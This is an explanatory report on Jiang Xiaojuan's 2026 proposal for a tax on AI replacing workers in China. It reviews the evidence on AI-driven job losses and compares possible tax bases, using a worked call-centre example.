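# Jiang Xiaojuan's 2026 proposal for an AI tax in China

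## What Jiang Xiaojuan proposed in June 2026

In June 2026 the Chinese economist Jiang Xiaojuan suggested that China explore a tax on the replacement of human workers by artificial intelligence (AI), alongside stronger protection for people who lose their jobs to it. She raised the idea in two speeches, one of them hosted by the business news group Caixin, which translates her term as "AI substitution tax". "Robot tax" is an older, broader term for a tax on machines or software that replace workers. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, made that idea famous in 2017, when he argued that if a robot takes over a job, the state should collect from it something like what it collected from the worker. The state collects income tax on a worker's salary, as well as social insurance contributions from employer and employee for pensions, health care, unemployment and work injury. Software earns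 no salary, so these payments stop when it takes over a job, just as the former employee may start to need support.

Jiang is a professor at the University of Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and directs the National Data Expert Advisory Committee, which advises the government on data policy. She earned her doctorate in economics at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, according to the blogger aritang in *AI for Good*, and later served as a deputy secretary-general of the State Council, China's central government, headed by the premier. The secretary-general and several deputies manage the council's daily business by preparing meetings, circulating documents and sorting out matters that fall between ministries. Jiang therefore knows how Chinese policy is made, but deputy secretaries-general do not set taxes, and she no longer holds the post.

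Her speeches therefore count as advice and don't commit anyone to act. They do get noticed. *Policy advisors advocate for taxing AI* (2026), a Trivium China briefing for subscribers who follow Chinese policy, covered the June speech within a week. But no public report links the tax to a ministry, a draft law or a date. The State Council sets policy on AI and jobs by issuing documents, such as the October 2026 employment guidelines, which Yuan Zhenshan welcomed in *创新谈丨AI时代稳就业要做好两个“加法”* (2026).

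### The two speeches

Jiang gave the speech that made the news on 17 June, at the Caixin Summer Summit. Caixin's conference page, *第九届财新夏季峰会* (2026), lists the summit in Hong Kong on 11 and 12 June and in Hangzhou on 16 and 17 June, so Jiang was speaking in Hangzhou. The main account in English is Caixin Global's *Former Chinese Official Proposes ‘AI Tax’ to Buffer Job Shocks* (2026). It reports that Jiang argued governments should give priority to strong social safety nets, rather than just putting more direct investment into AI, and that those safety nets might "potentially" include an AI tax. The tax was therefore one option within a broader argument for social protection, and a much smaller part of it than the headline suggests.

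Jiang expected trouble because, she argued, earlier technologies assisted people, while AI can now act on its own, which makes its effect on jobs unprecedented. A spreadsheet speeds up an accountant's work, but the firm still needs an accountant to use it. An AI agent that reads the invoices, books them and chases late payers may leave the accountant with nothing to do. Her claim about earlier technologies is too sweeping, though, since automatic telephone exchanges replaced switchboard operators. If AI is different, it is probably because it can take on so many kinds of work at once, which was the subject of her other June speech.

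Jiang spoke at the Fangtang forum, which a research institute at Tsinghua University organised. Caixin's Chinese site reported the speech on 26 June in *江小涓：AI时代新旧岗位再就业接口不畅，应加大救济力度* (2026), dating it only to "recently". Jiang compared AI with the ordinary rise and fall of industries. When textiles shrank and advanced manufacturing grew, she said, many laid-off mill workers could find similar work by changing employer or post. She likened this to a connector that still fits. AI, by contrast, cuts the same post in every industry, so a person who loses it in one industry has in effect lost it in the others too. The new posts that appear require completely different knowledge and skills. She made an exception only for very specialised skills.

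In economists' terms, the decline of textiles was a shock to an industry, while AI is a shock to occupations. A bookkeeper at a failing mill could take the same job at an electronics plant, but that move won't help a bookkeeper replaced by software, because the plant will use the same software.

This holds in full only if employers everywhere adopt AI at about the same pace, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Qi Ning (2026) reported in *蔡昉：AI就业冲击尚不明显，提前应对需把握关键窗口期* that in October Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, described AI use as uneven across industries, firms and time. On that view, workers lose the option of a sideways move gradually, and for some years a bookkeeper from an early adopter can still find work with a late one. Cai still argued for preparing now, in what Cai saw as a short quiet period.

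If Jiang is right that laid-off workers cannot move into comparable jobs, they need longer income support and more retraining. The headline on the Fangtang report calls for more relief, but ordinary taxation could fund that just as well as a charge on the firms replacing workers. Justifying such a charge requires a further premise. It might be that employers who replace staff leave the public to pay for a harm they have caused, or that the tax system already favours machines over workers and the charge would only offset that bias.

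Jiang seems to have had the tilt towards machines in mind. In the summary above Caixin's report, she recommends exploring a new tax related to AI substitution, or a compensation fee, and better balancing the tax burden between capital and labour. The list ends with the Chinese for "and so on", so it is presumably incomplete.

### What kind of charge

A tax is a compulsory payment to the state that gives the payer nothing specific in return, and the money normally goes into the general budget. Governments charge a fee for a specific reason, such as a service the payer receives or damage the payer causes, and often reserve the money for the same purpose. A compensation fee on AI would charge employers for the jobs they eliminate without legally being a tax. The two might feel identical to a company, but for a government they differ in who can create the charge and who can spend the proceeds.

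Either kind of charge needs a base, the thing on which the state levies it. This can be profits, wages, machines or computing use. The bill is the base multiplied by the rate, so a Chinese company with a taxable profit of 100 million yuan owes 25 million at the standard 25% corporate income tax rate. Companies already record profits and wages in their accounts, but not replacement, which would mean counting the clerks they would have hired without the software.

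Neither of Jiang's June speeches appears to be openly published in full, and the open reports give no rate, tax base, payer or use for the revenue. The payer could be a bank that lays off its call-centre staff or the AI company that sold the bank its software. A tax based only on dismissals would miss firms that stop recruiting but dismiss no one. Jiang presented the tax as part of a social safety net, which implies that displaced workers would benefit, but no report has her saying that the government should reserve the revenue for them.

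Life.ru's *В Китае предложили ввести «налог на ИИ» для защиты работников от автоматизации* (2026), a Russian news site's summary of the Caixin Global article, reports that Jiang proposed a second mechanism, in which AI companies would transfer part of their shares to a state fund. It also reports her saying that hiring for junior and mid-level office jobs has slowed in the United States, and that in China the fall in employment has hit graduates of mid-ranking universities hardest. No other open report confirms any of this. If Jiang did propose the share transfer, it would be a considerable addition to her proposal. The fund would earn money whenever AI companies do well, whether or not anyone has lost a job, and the cost would fall on the companies' shareholders instead of on the employers that use AI. The government would also not need to measure how many workers AI had replaced.

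### Other Chinese proposals

Such a tax had come up in Chinese policy circles before Jiang proposed it. In September 2025 Shan Zhiguang, a researcher at the State Information Center, a think tank under China's main economic planning agency, warned that widespread layoffs from AI could cause social unrest. Shan mentioned a robot tax that would transfer part of companies' gains from AI to disadvantaged workers. Bloomberg Tax's *China Must Prevent Mass Job Cuts From AI, Policy Adviser Says* (2025) presents this as one idea that scholars, some of them Chinese, had floated, so it is unclear whether Shan favoured it. The remark is still evidence that the idea was circulating in China at least nine months before Jiang's speeches.

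In March 2026 the World Internet Conference (2026), which is based in Beijing, published an opinion piece supporting an AI tax like the one Gates proposed. The revenue would fund retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, regardless of work). Jiang's proposal is narrower. According to the publicly available reports, she recommended relief for people who lose their jobs, with no payment to the whole population.

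The most developed Chinese version came after Jiang's, at the start of October, when Li Wenlong, who heads a digital-economy research institute in Zhejiang, set it out for the financial news outlet Yicai. In *李文龙：AI加速发展期需构建社会新平衡体系*, Li (2026) proposes tax breaks for AI research and basic algorithms, and a moderate tax on commercial uses of AI that replace workers on a large scale and earn excess monopoly profits. Li also argues that as AI takes over more work, the taxes that the state raises from labour will dry up, and with them its means of redistributing income. This argument is absent from the reports of Jiang's speeches.

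| | Jiang, June 2026 | Li, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the charge | Replacement of workers by AI | Large-scale replacement by commercial AI that also earns excess monopoly profits |
| Legal form | A new tax or a compensation fee | A special AI tax |
| Base | None in the open reports | No precise base |
| Rate | None in the open reports | "Moderate", with different tiers |
| Relief for AI developers | None in the open reports | Tax breaks for research and basic algorithms |
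| Use of the money | None in the open reports | Retraining, support for the unemployed, investment in skills |

Even Li does not give a figure. Li's trigger also looks harder to apply than Jiang's, because a tax office would have to show both that a firm had replaced workers on a large scale and that its profits were excessive.

### Before and after June

Jiang spoke about AI throughout 2026, not only when she proposed the tax. On 7 March, at a university in Chongqing, she set out a framework for judging whether AI does good. According to aritang's summary, AI easily meets the framework's standard for efficiency but, for now, not for fairness, because wealth gathers with a few innovators while middle and low earners suffer most from losing work to machines. The remedies did not include a tax; they were innovation that includes more people, government efforts to match job-replacing AI with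 new jobs, and stronger long-term safety nets.

Jiang spoke more sharply later that month at the Boao Forum, an annual conference on the island of Hainan. She said that AI applications that improve neither service quality nor the environment, "but simply replace human labour", needed careful scrutiny, and that the market alone should not decide how AI gets used. She added: "When [technology] causes extreme harm to people, the government must step in." Ji reports in *Job fears, security risks spark call for Chinese government ‘red lines’* (South China Morning Post) that she spoke on Tuesday, which was 24 March, though the accompanying photograph is dated the 25th.

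Jiang's tone was different by 18 May, when she told a finance forum in Chengdu that she wanted strict preventive rules for serious dangers to the state and society. For most other matters she preferred responsive regulation, in which the authorities act once a problem has appeared, so that AI has room to develop. She argued that companies depend on their users, and that public opposition had several times forced AI developers to correct themselves before governments knew of the problem. Tsinghua PBCSF (2026), the university finance school that organised the forum, reports that she also welcomed AI as a cure for low productivity in services, which otherwise slows growth as services take up a larger share of the economy.

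That last point is slightly at odds with the June speeches. Higher productivity in services means fewer workers are needed, unless demand grows as fast as productivity. The gains Jiang welcomed in May therefore at least partly explain the job losses that worried her in June.

Jiang had also favoured light regulation before May. In 2025 Jiang had recommended a few binding state rules supplemented by many voluntary ones, as aritang records, and had warned that a larger role for government could distort competition and hide corrupt procurement. A tax is less of a departure from these views than it looks, because it leaves firms free to use AI as they wish while making some uses more expensive. An economist wary of official discretion might well prefer that to having officials scrutinise applications one by one.

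In October she sounded calmer about jobs but no less impressed by the technology. On the 15th she told a conference of quantitative investors that AI had progressed well beyond what experts in the field expected, according to Eastmoney's *江小涓：AI创新“生而为全球” 技术与资本加速融合* (2026). Five days later, on a panel at the Bund Summit, a finance conference in Shanghai, she said AI had not yet hit employment very hard because it mainly affected repetitive and predictable office support work. Junior white-collar jobs had suffered most, and there had been no large-scale direct layoffs.

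Her example was the screen industry. *江小涓谈AI对就业的影响* (Economists' Circle, 2026), an account on the Sina news portal, reports that employment in films and series had fallen from 1.3 million to 700,000 as AI took over stages of production, while short dramas had created more than a million jobs. It gives no source for these figures, which imply a gain of some 400,000 jobs across the industry. The example is a strange one for Jiang to choose, because an editor who leaves a television series for short dramas has made exactly the sideways move that she described in June as blocked. Perhaps few of the 600,000 displaced workers managed it and newcomers took most of the new work; Jiang did stress that ordinary people and the young could now make a living from small audiences. Industry totals don't show whether this happened.

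In Shanghai, Jiang made a different suggestion on tax. She said that companies that buy equipment get value-added tax refunds and other relief, while companies that take on workers have no comparable stable, built-in incentive. Tax rules should therefore favour firms that keep and create jobs, she argued. *周小川、Jason FURMAN等共话AI产生的宏观影响*, Chang Peiqi's (2026) report for the Shanghai Securities News, includes the same recommendation that the tax system should do more to encourage hiring. Whether the equipment refund favours machines over people is open to dispute, and is discussed below with the taxes on capital and labour.

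A charge for replacing workers and a reward for hiring them both change the relative cost of, say, a clerk and a program. The charge makes the program more expensive, while the reward makes the clerk cheaper. The charge also brings in money that could pay for the safety nets Jiang wanted in June, whereas the reward costs the government money, so the safety nets would need another source of funding.

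Jiang's diagnosis probably did not change. An effect can be unprecedented in kind and still small so far, and she said in Shanghai that AI's influence on employment would continue to unfold. She spoke of safety nets in March, June and October, and the October advice on tax followed her earlier call at the Fangtang forum for a better balance between capital and labour. The policy she proposed did change. In March she wanted scrutiny of certain uses of AI, in June she raised a possible new levy, and in October she suggested better treatment for employers. Neither report of the October panel mentions a levy, but both are short, so the omission does not mean she withdrew the idea.

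Some of the variation may reflect the audience. On 6 November, at a session on consumption that the Ministry of Commerce hosted in Shanghai, Jiang talked about how AI stimulates spending and gives ordinary people access to culture and creative work that only the rich and well educated used to enjoy. *江小涓：AI带来经济增长新动能，还带来便利与平权* (Yi Xing, 2026) mentions neither lost jobs nor a tax, but that doesn't show that she had retreated from her proposal. Her October remarks are harder to discount because she was answering the question of jobs directly. If her answer was right, the tax she floated in June would be a precaution against a harm that had only begun to appear.

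## Establishing whether AI is displacing workers in China

The case for a tax on displacement depends on evidence that AI is displacing workers. AI can harm a worker in three ways: an employer dismisses her, an employer never advertises the job she would have filled, or she moves to a job that pays less. Dismissals show up in company records and court cases, and fewer openings show up in job advertisements. Lower pay shows up only in data that track the same person across employers, which are the hardest to get.

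The unemployment rate can miss displacement by AI. It counts people who have no work, are available for it and are looking for it. China follows the international convention that one hour of paid work in the survey week makes a person employed, so a translator who loses her job in March and delivers meals in April does not count as unemployed in April. The rate can also miss the effects of reduced hiring. If 100 people leave a firm of 1,000 in a year and it replaces only 60 of them, it has cut 40 jobs without dismissing anyone. Some of the graduates who would have filled those jobs take worse ones, and others enrol for a master's degree, which removes them from the youth unemployment figures because those exclude students.

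The rate also rises for reasons unrelated to AI. In March 2026 unemployment among people aged 25 to 29 reached 7.7%, up from 7.2% a year earlier and the highest since China began publishing a separate figure for that age group more than two years before. Bloomberg's *Unemployment Engulfs Key Chinese Age Group as AI Use Spreads* attributes the rise to seasonal pressures and the effects of the war in Iran, with AI as an additional risk. The rate alone is not enough to determine how much each contributed to the half-point increase.

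### Layoffs

Some Chinese employers have dismissed people and given AI as the reason. *'AI Employees' Are More Useful*, in Workers' Daily, the newspaper of China's official trade union federation, describes companies that ended workers' contracts on the ground that AI had replaced their posts. Fortune's *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (2026) reports that Fei Zhaojun, a software engineer in Beijing, was laid off along with 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked that question.

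Cases like these don't show how common such layoffs are, and an employer's stated reason isn't fully reliable. A company with falling sales may prefer to blame technology. But companies in China also have good reason to keep quiet about AI, because courts in Beijing and Hangzhou have sided with dismissed workers and the government has warned technology companies not to cut jobs as they adopt AI, according to Bloomberg's *AI wave sparks alarm in China with call to protect worker rights*.

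The most useful survey of employers comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Between June and August 2026 it questioned 8,000 employers and tens of thousands of workers in 14 countries. Mark Pearson, the acting head of its employment directorate, described the results in Shanghai in October, and 新浪财经's *2026外滩年会｜当AI重塑劳动力市场，制度应如何前瞻适配？* (2026) has the transcript. Among employers that used AI, 11% had reduced their workforce. Of that 11%, only 9% had done so because of AI. The share of AI-using employers that cut jobs because of AI is therefore:

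0.11 × 0.09 = 0.0099, or about 1%

In other words, out of every 1,000 firms that use AI, 110 cut staff, about ten of them because of AI. Pearson put this share at "about 1% to 2%", though the two percentages support only the lower end of that range. Pearson also said that more firms planned to expand their workforce with the help of AI.

This figure measures the share of firms, not the share of jobs. A bank that closes a call centre with 5,000 staff counts the same as a bakery that lets its bookkeeper go. A growing firm that keeps its headcount level by not hiring junior staff isn't counted.

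The result may not apply to China either. China is not an OECD member, and the countries Pearson named were the United States, Japan and several in Europe. *China's AI Jobs Problem* (Farquharson, 2026), which surveys Chinese economists' views, explains that Chinese firms are under unusual pressure to save money because demand is weak and further investment brings diminishing returns. The pressure to save money could push the Chinese share above 1%. Pressure from courts and officials could lower it, but also encourage firms to shrink by leaving posts empty.

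Chinese surveys have mostly asked whether firms use AI, rather than whether they have cut jobs because of it. *人工智能技术进步如何影响不平等？* (Li Lixing and Wang Anqi, 2026), a Peking University review of the research, cites the 2024 economic census, in which about 20% of firms used AI. It also cites a university survey from early 2026, which found that 25.5% of very small businesses did. If the OECD's 1% applied to these AI users, between about one in 500 and one in 400 Chinese firms would have cut jobs because of AI. This is only an illustration, but it fits Jiang's remark in October that there had been no large-scale direct layoffs.

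That may be changing. In November the Russian news agency Prime summarised a newer Bloomberg report on waves of layoffs in China. The summary, *Волны увольнений* (2026), says the spread of AI is hitting young professionals hardest.

### The figure of 70 million

A far larger estimate, that 70 million jobs face displacement, has circulated since at least April. It comes from Citigroup, the American bank, but the web description of Stanciuc's (2026) *China's Workers' Daily calls for AI labour protections* attributes it to the newspaper. The summary at the top of the same article correctly credits Citigroup. Bloomberg had reported the estimate alongside its account of a Workers' Daily editorial, which is probably how the two became linked. The editorial, Zhang Weijie's (2026) *As the AI Wave Rolls In*, is much calmer and describes the groups of workers affected so far as limited.

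Citi's chief China economist, Xiangrong Yu, gave the number in April on the bank's podcast *China's AI-Driven New Economy* (2026). Yu estimated that around 30% of employment in China is highly exposed to AI and that "out of that, about 9.6%", or some 70 million jobs, could be at risk of displacement. The wording suggests 9.6% of the exposed jobs, but 70 million is 9.6% of about 730 million, roughly the size of China's whole workforce. If the 9.6% applied only to the exposed jobs, the total would be about 21 million.

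A job is exposed if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks. This doesn't mean the job will disappear, since an accountant who works faster may take on more clients. The 70 million are the exposed jobs that Citi considers at risk of replacement. The figure is an estimate of what could happen, with no date given, and not a count of jobs lost.

Yu said on the same podcast that displacement had been limited so far, because people in China mostly used AI privately and few employers had formally introduced it. Yu based this on a survey of 1,800 people, which Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) describes as a study of how consumers use AI products. The survey is decent evidence about who uses chatbots and for what, but weak evidence about layoffs.

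### Openings that never appear

The best-known Chinese finding comes from Zhang Dandan, a labour economist and deputy dean at Peking University's National School of Development, who told Caixin in June that companies were freezing or reducing outside recruitment, especially for entry-level posts, rather than dismissing current staff. Caixin's *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs* (2026) reports that overall employment and unemployment rates had stayed stable. At a conference in Shanghai a month earlier, Zhang had presented three ways of measuring AI's effect. *Will AI Replace Our Work?* (Yang, 2026) reports that these showed adjustments in entry-level hiring and a gap between what AI could theoretically take over and what people used it for.

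Part of this work is an index of how exposed each Chinese occupation is to AI. As Li and Wang describe it, Zhang and colleagues extracted job duties from about 1.25 million advertisements posted on the recruitment site Zhaopin between January 2018 and May 2024. They matched these duties to 2,087 work activities in O*NET, an American database of occupations, and used an AI tool to score how easily a language model could take over each activity. They then calculated a score for each job, weighting the activities by their importance, and averaged the job scores for each occupation. Earlier researchers had usually applied American scores to Chinese job titles, which is inaccurate when an "administrative assistant" does different work in the two countries.

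Caixin's *The AI job shock is coming* (2026) describes an index that ranks accountants and programmers as more exposed to AI than manual workers whose jobs involve physical interaction. The index is based on what AI could do, so to find out whether AI has reduced hiring, researchers have to compare how advertisements for more and less exposed jobs have changed.

PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) sorted Chinese occupations into four groups by exposure to AI and counted online job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Over that period, advertisements fell by 47% in the most exposed group and rose by 16% in the least exposed. The gap looks large, and it is in the direction Jiang would expect.

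The timing makes it less convincing. The comparison starts almost five years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and in those years the pandemic, a property slump and a government crackdown on technology and private tutoring companies all hurt office recruitment. Between 2024 and 2025, as AI tools became much more capable, advertisements in the most exposed group rose from 4.4 million to 4.6 million, while PwC recorded declines in less exposed groups. One would expect the opposite if AI were the main cause of the long fall. PwC also warns that its data over-represent formal employers such as banks and technology firms.

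Hu Lianyi and colleagues (2026), whose work Li and Wang summarise, studied an earlier period and estimated that AI added about 1.137 million job openings on net between 2016 and 2021, or 2.6% of the new openings on the recruitment platform. They combined job advertisements with patents and separated AI's effect into the tasks it replaces, assists and creates. Their data end before ChatGPT, so the study offers little evidence about the systems that worry Jiang. Even in that period, the gains went disproportionately to experienced workers.

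The clearest evidence of a fall in junior employment comes from the United States. Li and Wang cite Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025), who found in payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell by about 13% relative to other workers, while employment of more experienced workers in those occupations held steady or grew. They also cite Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), who found that American firms adopting generative AI sharply reduced junior hiring after 2023, with graduates of mid-ranking colleges hit hardest. Life.ru attributes a very similar remark about Chinese graduates to Jiang.

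The same may have happened in China, but this is less certain than Zhang suggested in the interview. In their review, published in August, Li and Wang, who work at the same school, leave to future research the question of whether generative AI has reduced the hiring of interns, new graduates and junior office workers. Zhang's finding is plausible and fits the American results, but China does not yet have a published equivalent of the American payroll study.

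Cai Fang told the October panel in Shanghai that some of the decline in hiring is real replacement, such as the fall in hiring of new programmers. Other employers expect AI to change their needs, so for now they neither dismiss nor recruit. Those openings might return if AI proves less useful than expected, but otherwise they might disappear for good. In both cases, graduates have fewer openings this year. Qi reports that Cai also argued that AI has devalued the entry-level skills young workers used to bring, which suggests that Cai does not expect all the openings to come back.

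### Whether displaced workers can move sideways

Jiang bases her case for more relief on the claim that workers replaced by AI cannot find a similar job in another industry. Researchers could test this directly by following laid-off office workers for a few years and recording how long they searched for work, what occupation they entered and what they earned. Li and Wang cite no Chinese study that does this for AI, and they call for data that link workers to employers over time. The remaining evidence is indirect and mixed.

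Zhang said in the interview that even where small-scale layoffs occurred, many of the workers found new jobs quickly. This counts against Jiang, because it would be hard to explain if every industry had closed the same posts at once. Li Lixing and Mo Yiqing (2025) studied job applications and found that women were keener than men to apply for occupations highly exposed to AI and tended to use their professional skills to look for work across industries, which is the move Jiang describes as blocked. However, applications don't show whether the applicants were offered jobs, and the laid-off workers Zhang described may have earned less in their new jobs.

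Other findings suggest that the move is getting harder. Yu Hang and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.62 million matches between applicants and posts from January 2021 to July 2025. After ChatGPT arrived, workers' education fitted their posts better in highly exposed occupations than in others, partly because employers stated their needs more clearly and partly because they asked for higher qualifications and more skills. A bookkeeper can still apply to the electronics plant, but the job may now require a degree and some data analysis. On PwC's index of skill change, required skills changed more between 2019 and 2025 in the most exposed occupations (an average score of 10.0) than in the least exposed (6.2). The correlation is weak (0.32), and many exposed occupations changed little.

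Zhang Yi and Jiang Shan (2026) found that ChatGPT's arrival lowered daily pay by about 19.9% on average in the most exposed kinds of gig work in China, mainly writing, translation, design, programming and web editing. Their study covered more than five million online advertisements for part-time jobs from July 2022 to June 2023. They attributed the fall to weaker demand from employers, not to an influx of job seekers.

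The effect is surprisingly large, given that the data end only seven months after the launch of ChatGPT, which OpenAI never officially offered in mainland China. The data also record the pay that employers advertised, not what individual workers earned before and after. But the study does show that freelancing in the same trade, an obvious option for a laid-off translator or designer, had become worse paid.

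Displaced workers are also becoming more likely to end up in jobs without a standard employment contract. According to Li and Wang, Liu Hang and colleagues (2025) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's exposure to AI increased the share of these flexible workers in its labour demand by 1.13 percentage points. The firms used AI together with cheaper flexible staff to replace some full-time employees who had little education or experience. The effect is modest, but it means that displaced workers may lose job security as well as income.

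China has a longer record with industrial robots. Several studies in Li and Wang's review found that factories which installed robots did not necessarily employ fewer people, because lower costs let them sell more and hire for other tasks. Some workers moved from heavy, repetitive jobs to lighter and more varied ones, but workers with weak skills, informal workers and women found the adjustment harder. Wang Linhui and colleagues (2024) found that some people with little schooling moved up because smart equipment let them do new tasks, while others who could not adapt risked losing their jobs and taking lower pay.

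The robot evidence suggests that displaced workers can generally find other work, but this may not hold for AI. Yu pointed out on the Citi podcast that services used to absorb people displaced from manufacturing, and that AI now threatens services too. Cai argued in Shanghai that because AI starts with relatively skilled jobs, the people it replaces can only move down into less productive, lower-paid work. Farquharson finds that other Chinese economists share this fear.

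Jiang's claim is therefore too strong as stated, since at least some displaced workers find new jobs. It is more believable that most displaced office workers find work but many earn less and have less job security. That would still support some compensation, and the size of the pay loss would matter a great deal in setting the tax rate. No Chinese study has yet measured this loss for workers displaced by AI.

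### Gross and net losses in film and television

Even good data would not settle whether to count gross or net job losses, as the screen industry figures that Jiang gave in October show. According to the Economists' Circle report, films and long series lost 600,000 jobs, or 46% of their original total, but short dramas, made in brief episodes for phones, added enough jobs to give the industry a net gain of at least 400,000.

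The net figure shows whether the industry employs more people than before, while the gross figure is closer to the number who may need help. A 50-year-old set builder who loses work doesn't benefit when a 22-year-old starts making short dramas. A government that looked only at the net figure would conclude that the industry had no displaced workers to compensate. But the gross figure overstates AI's effect, because some of those jobs would have been lost without AI as audiences moved from long series to short ones.

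The figures also count every job equally, regardless of pay, hours, contract length or social insurance. Probably few creators with small audiences earn as much as a salaried film editor. If the million or more new jobs include people who work on a short drama for a week and then wait for the next one, the total considerably overstates the gain.

Some of the new jobs may already have gone. PBS News' *Workers in China worry over being replaced* (2026) reports that live-action short dramas were down by about 75% in early 2026 as AI-generated ones spread. Farquharson reports that the AI versions now face oversupply and an audience backlash, and that young people are asking online whether jobs making them will last or also go to AI.

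## Choosing what to tax

Jiang called for a tax on job replacement but did not say what a tax office should measure. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists American options, from taxes on data-centre electricity to taxes on robotaxis. Only four are automation taxes on employers, and most of the others fall on companies that build, house or sell AI. The main choices for China are to tax each job replaced, the AI systems a firm owns, its spending on AI, or the unusually high profits of AI companies.

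An invented firm shows how these differ. It answers calls for banks and insurers and has 500 staff, each costing it 100,000 yuan a year in pay and social insurance contributions. It cuts 100 posts, saving 10 million yuan a year, and spends 3 million of that on AI services that handle the same calls, so it is 7 million yuan a year better off. The tax rates below are also invented.

### Jobs replaced

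The most literal version of Jiang's idea is a one-off charge on the employer for each job that AI replaces. At 20,000 yuan a job, the invented firm would owe 2 million yuan. Its savings would cover that in under four months, so it would probably cut the jobs anyway. At 200,000 yuan a job, it would owe 20 million yuan, which its savings would take almost three years to cover, so it might well keep its staff.

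Social insurance records show the tax office that the firm's headcount has fallen from 500 to 400, but not whether the cause was AI or something else, such as losing a client. The firm's managers know, but if they said it was AI, the firm would have to pay the tax. The tax office could instead tax every AI user whose headcount falls, whatever the reason. But if Chinese firms resemble those in the OECD survey, that rule would tax the wrong firm about nine times out of ten.

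A firm can avoid a charge that applies only to dismissals by freezing recruitment, which Zhang Dandan found Chinese companies were already doing. If a fifth of its staff leave each year, a firm of 500 would shrink to 400 in twelve months without dismissing anyone. Charging for every fall in headcount would prevent this, but a firm could still move staff to an outsourcing company before cutting their jobs, or use flexible workers who never appear on its payroll.

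The charge also depends on a firm's history. A new firm that opened with 400 staff and the same AI services could answer just as many calls and owe nothing, because it never employed the other 100 people. This advantage is modest at 20,000 yuan a post, but at 200,000 it defeats the purpose of the charge. The established firm keeps its 100 staff, costs 7 million yuan a year more to run than the new firm and loses contracts to it, so the 100 jobs disappear anyway. The charge would also make firms more reluctant to hire, since they may later have to pay to replace each new employee.

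Officials could try to tax the newcomer by setting a staffing norm, say 500 people for this volume of calls, and charging any firm that employs fewer. The two firms would then pay the same. But a firm that needs fewer people because it trains them better would also pay, and officials would have to maintain a norm for every line of business.

### AI systems owned

A robot tax in the narrow sense is an annual charge on the owner of the machines or software that do the work, so it requires a definition of the thing owned. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). The question has no good answer for call-centre software, because a single program can take a thousand calls at once.

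Taxing the value of the equipment removes the need to count it. If the invented firm bought servers for 6 million yuan and ran its own AI on them, a 5% annual tax would cost it 300,000 yuan. But the firm buys AI as a service and owns none of the equipment, so neither it nor the newcomer owes anything. The owner of the data centre owes the tax instead, and may pass some of it on in higher prices, or avoid it if the data centre is abroad. A tax on ownership therefore encourages firms to rent, whether or not anyone loses a job. It would also cause disputes over servers that run AI for part of the day and payroll for the rest.

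### Spending on AI

Many AI companies bill by the token, a piece of text, such as a word or part of one, that a language model reads or produces. A government can tax the AI services a firm buys, the tokens, or the computing power behind them, and collect the money from the buyer or the supplier. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said that his company would be willing to pay a 10% token tax (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). At that rate, the invented firm would owe 300,000 yuan a year on its 3 million yuan of AI services, and so would the newcomer, which buys the same services.

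The newcomer loses its advantage, and the tax office needs only invoices. But the amount owed no longer depends on whether AI has replaced anyone. A third firm that kept all 500 staff and bought the same services to help them give better answers would also pay 300,000 yuan, so the tax discourages AI that assists workers as much as AI that replaces them.

Firms would avoid the tax by arranging not to be invoiced for AI. A supplier could include AI in a general software subscription without pricing it separately, or a firm could use its own computers to run an open-weight model, which anyone can download. A flat tax per token has another weakness. Models split text into tokens differently, so the tax on the same sentence would be lower for a model with longer tokens. A tax set as a percentage of the price avoids that problem but raises less revenue per use as AI gets cheaper.

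The government could collect a tax on computing power from data centres, which are large, hard to hide and fitted with electricity meters. But data centres also run online shops, video sites and banks, so this tax base is even less closely tied to job losses.

### Unusually high profits

Economists divide a company's profit into a normal return, the least that investors would accept for putting up the money, and rent, which is anything above that. Suppose the invented call-centre firm's AI supplier has invested 100 million yuan and makes 25 million a year, when its investors would have accepted 10 million. A 40% tax on the extra 15 million raises 6 million yuan. In principle the tax doesn't discourage investment, since the investors still get more than they needed. The call-centre firm isn't an AI company, so it owes nothing, however many people it replaces.

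The main difficulty is distinguishing rent from a reward for risk. If ten companies each invest 100 million yuan in AI and nine fail, the survivor's huge profit may be no more than investors needed to take the risk. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) note in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that a tax that fell only on rent would have to treat losses the same way as gains, which is difficult in practice. Companies could also shift profits to affiliates in places with lower taxes. There may also be little to collect for now. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit, while the large American companies that sell AI infrastructure make a great deal.

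The table gives the three call-centre firms' tax bills in yuan. The rates are arbitrary, so the useful comparison is between firms in the same row.

| Base and invented rate | Firm that cuts 100 posts | New firm that never hired them | Firm that keeps all 500 staff and buys the same AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 for each post replaced, paid once | 2 million | 0 | 0 |
| 5% a year of the value of AI equipment owned | 0 | 0 | 0 |
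| 10% of yearly spending on AI services | 300,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 40% of AI companies' profits above a normal return | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the charge per job distinguishes the firm that replaced workers from the one that kept them, but the newcomer would not pay it. China's ordinary corporate income tax already taxes part of the gain, without requiring a definition of AI. If the established firm keeps the whole 7 million yuan as extra taxable profit, it pays 1.75 million yuan more a year at the standard 25% rate.

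### AI for consumers and AI in production

A government that taxes spending on AI has to decide whose spending to tax. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would tax AI services sold to consumers and exempt AI that businesses use in production. A household would pay tax on its chatbot subscription, but a factory or laboratory would pay none on its AI. Korinek has an unpaid seat on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.

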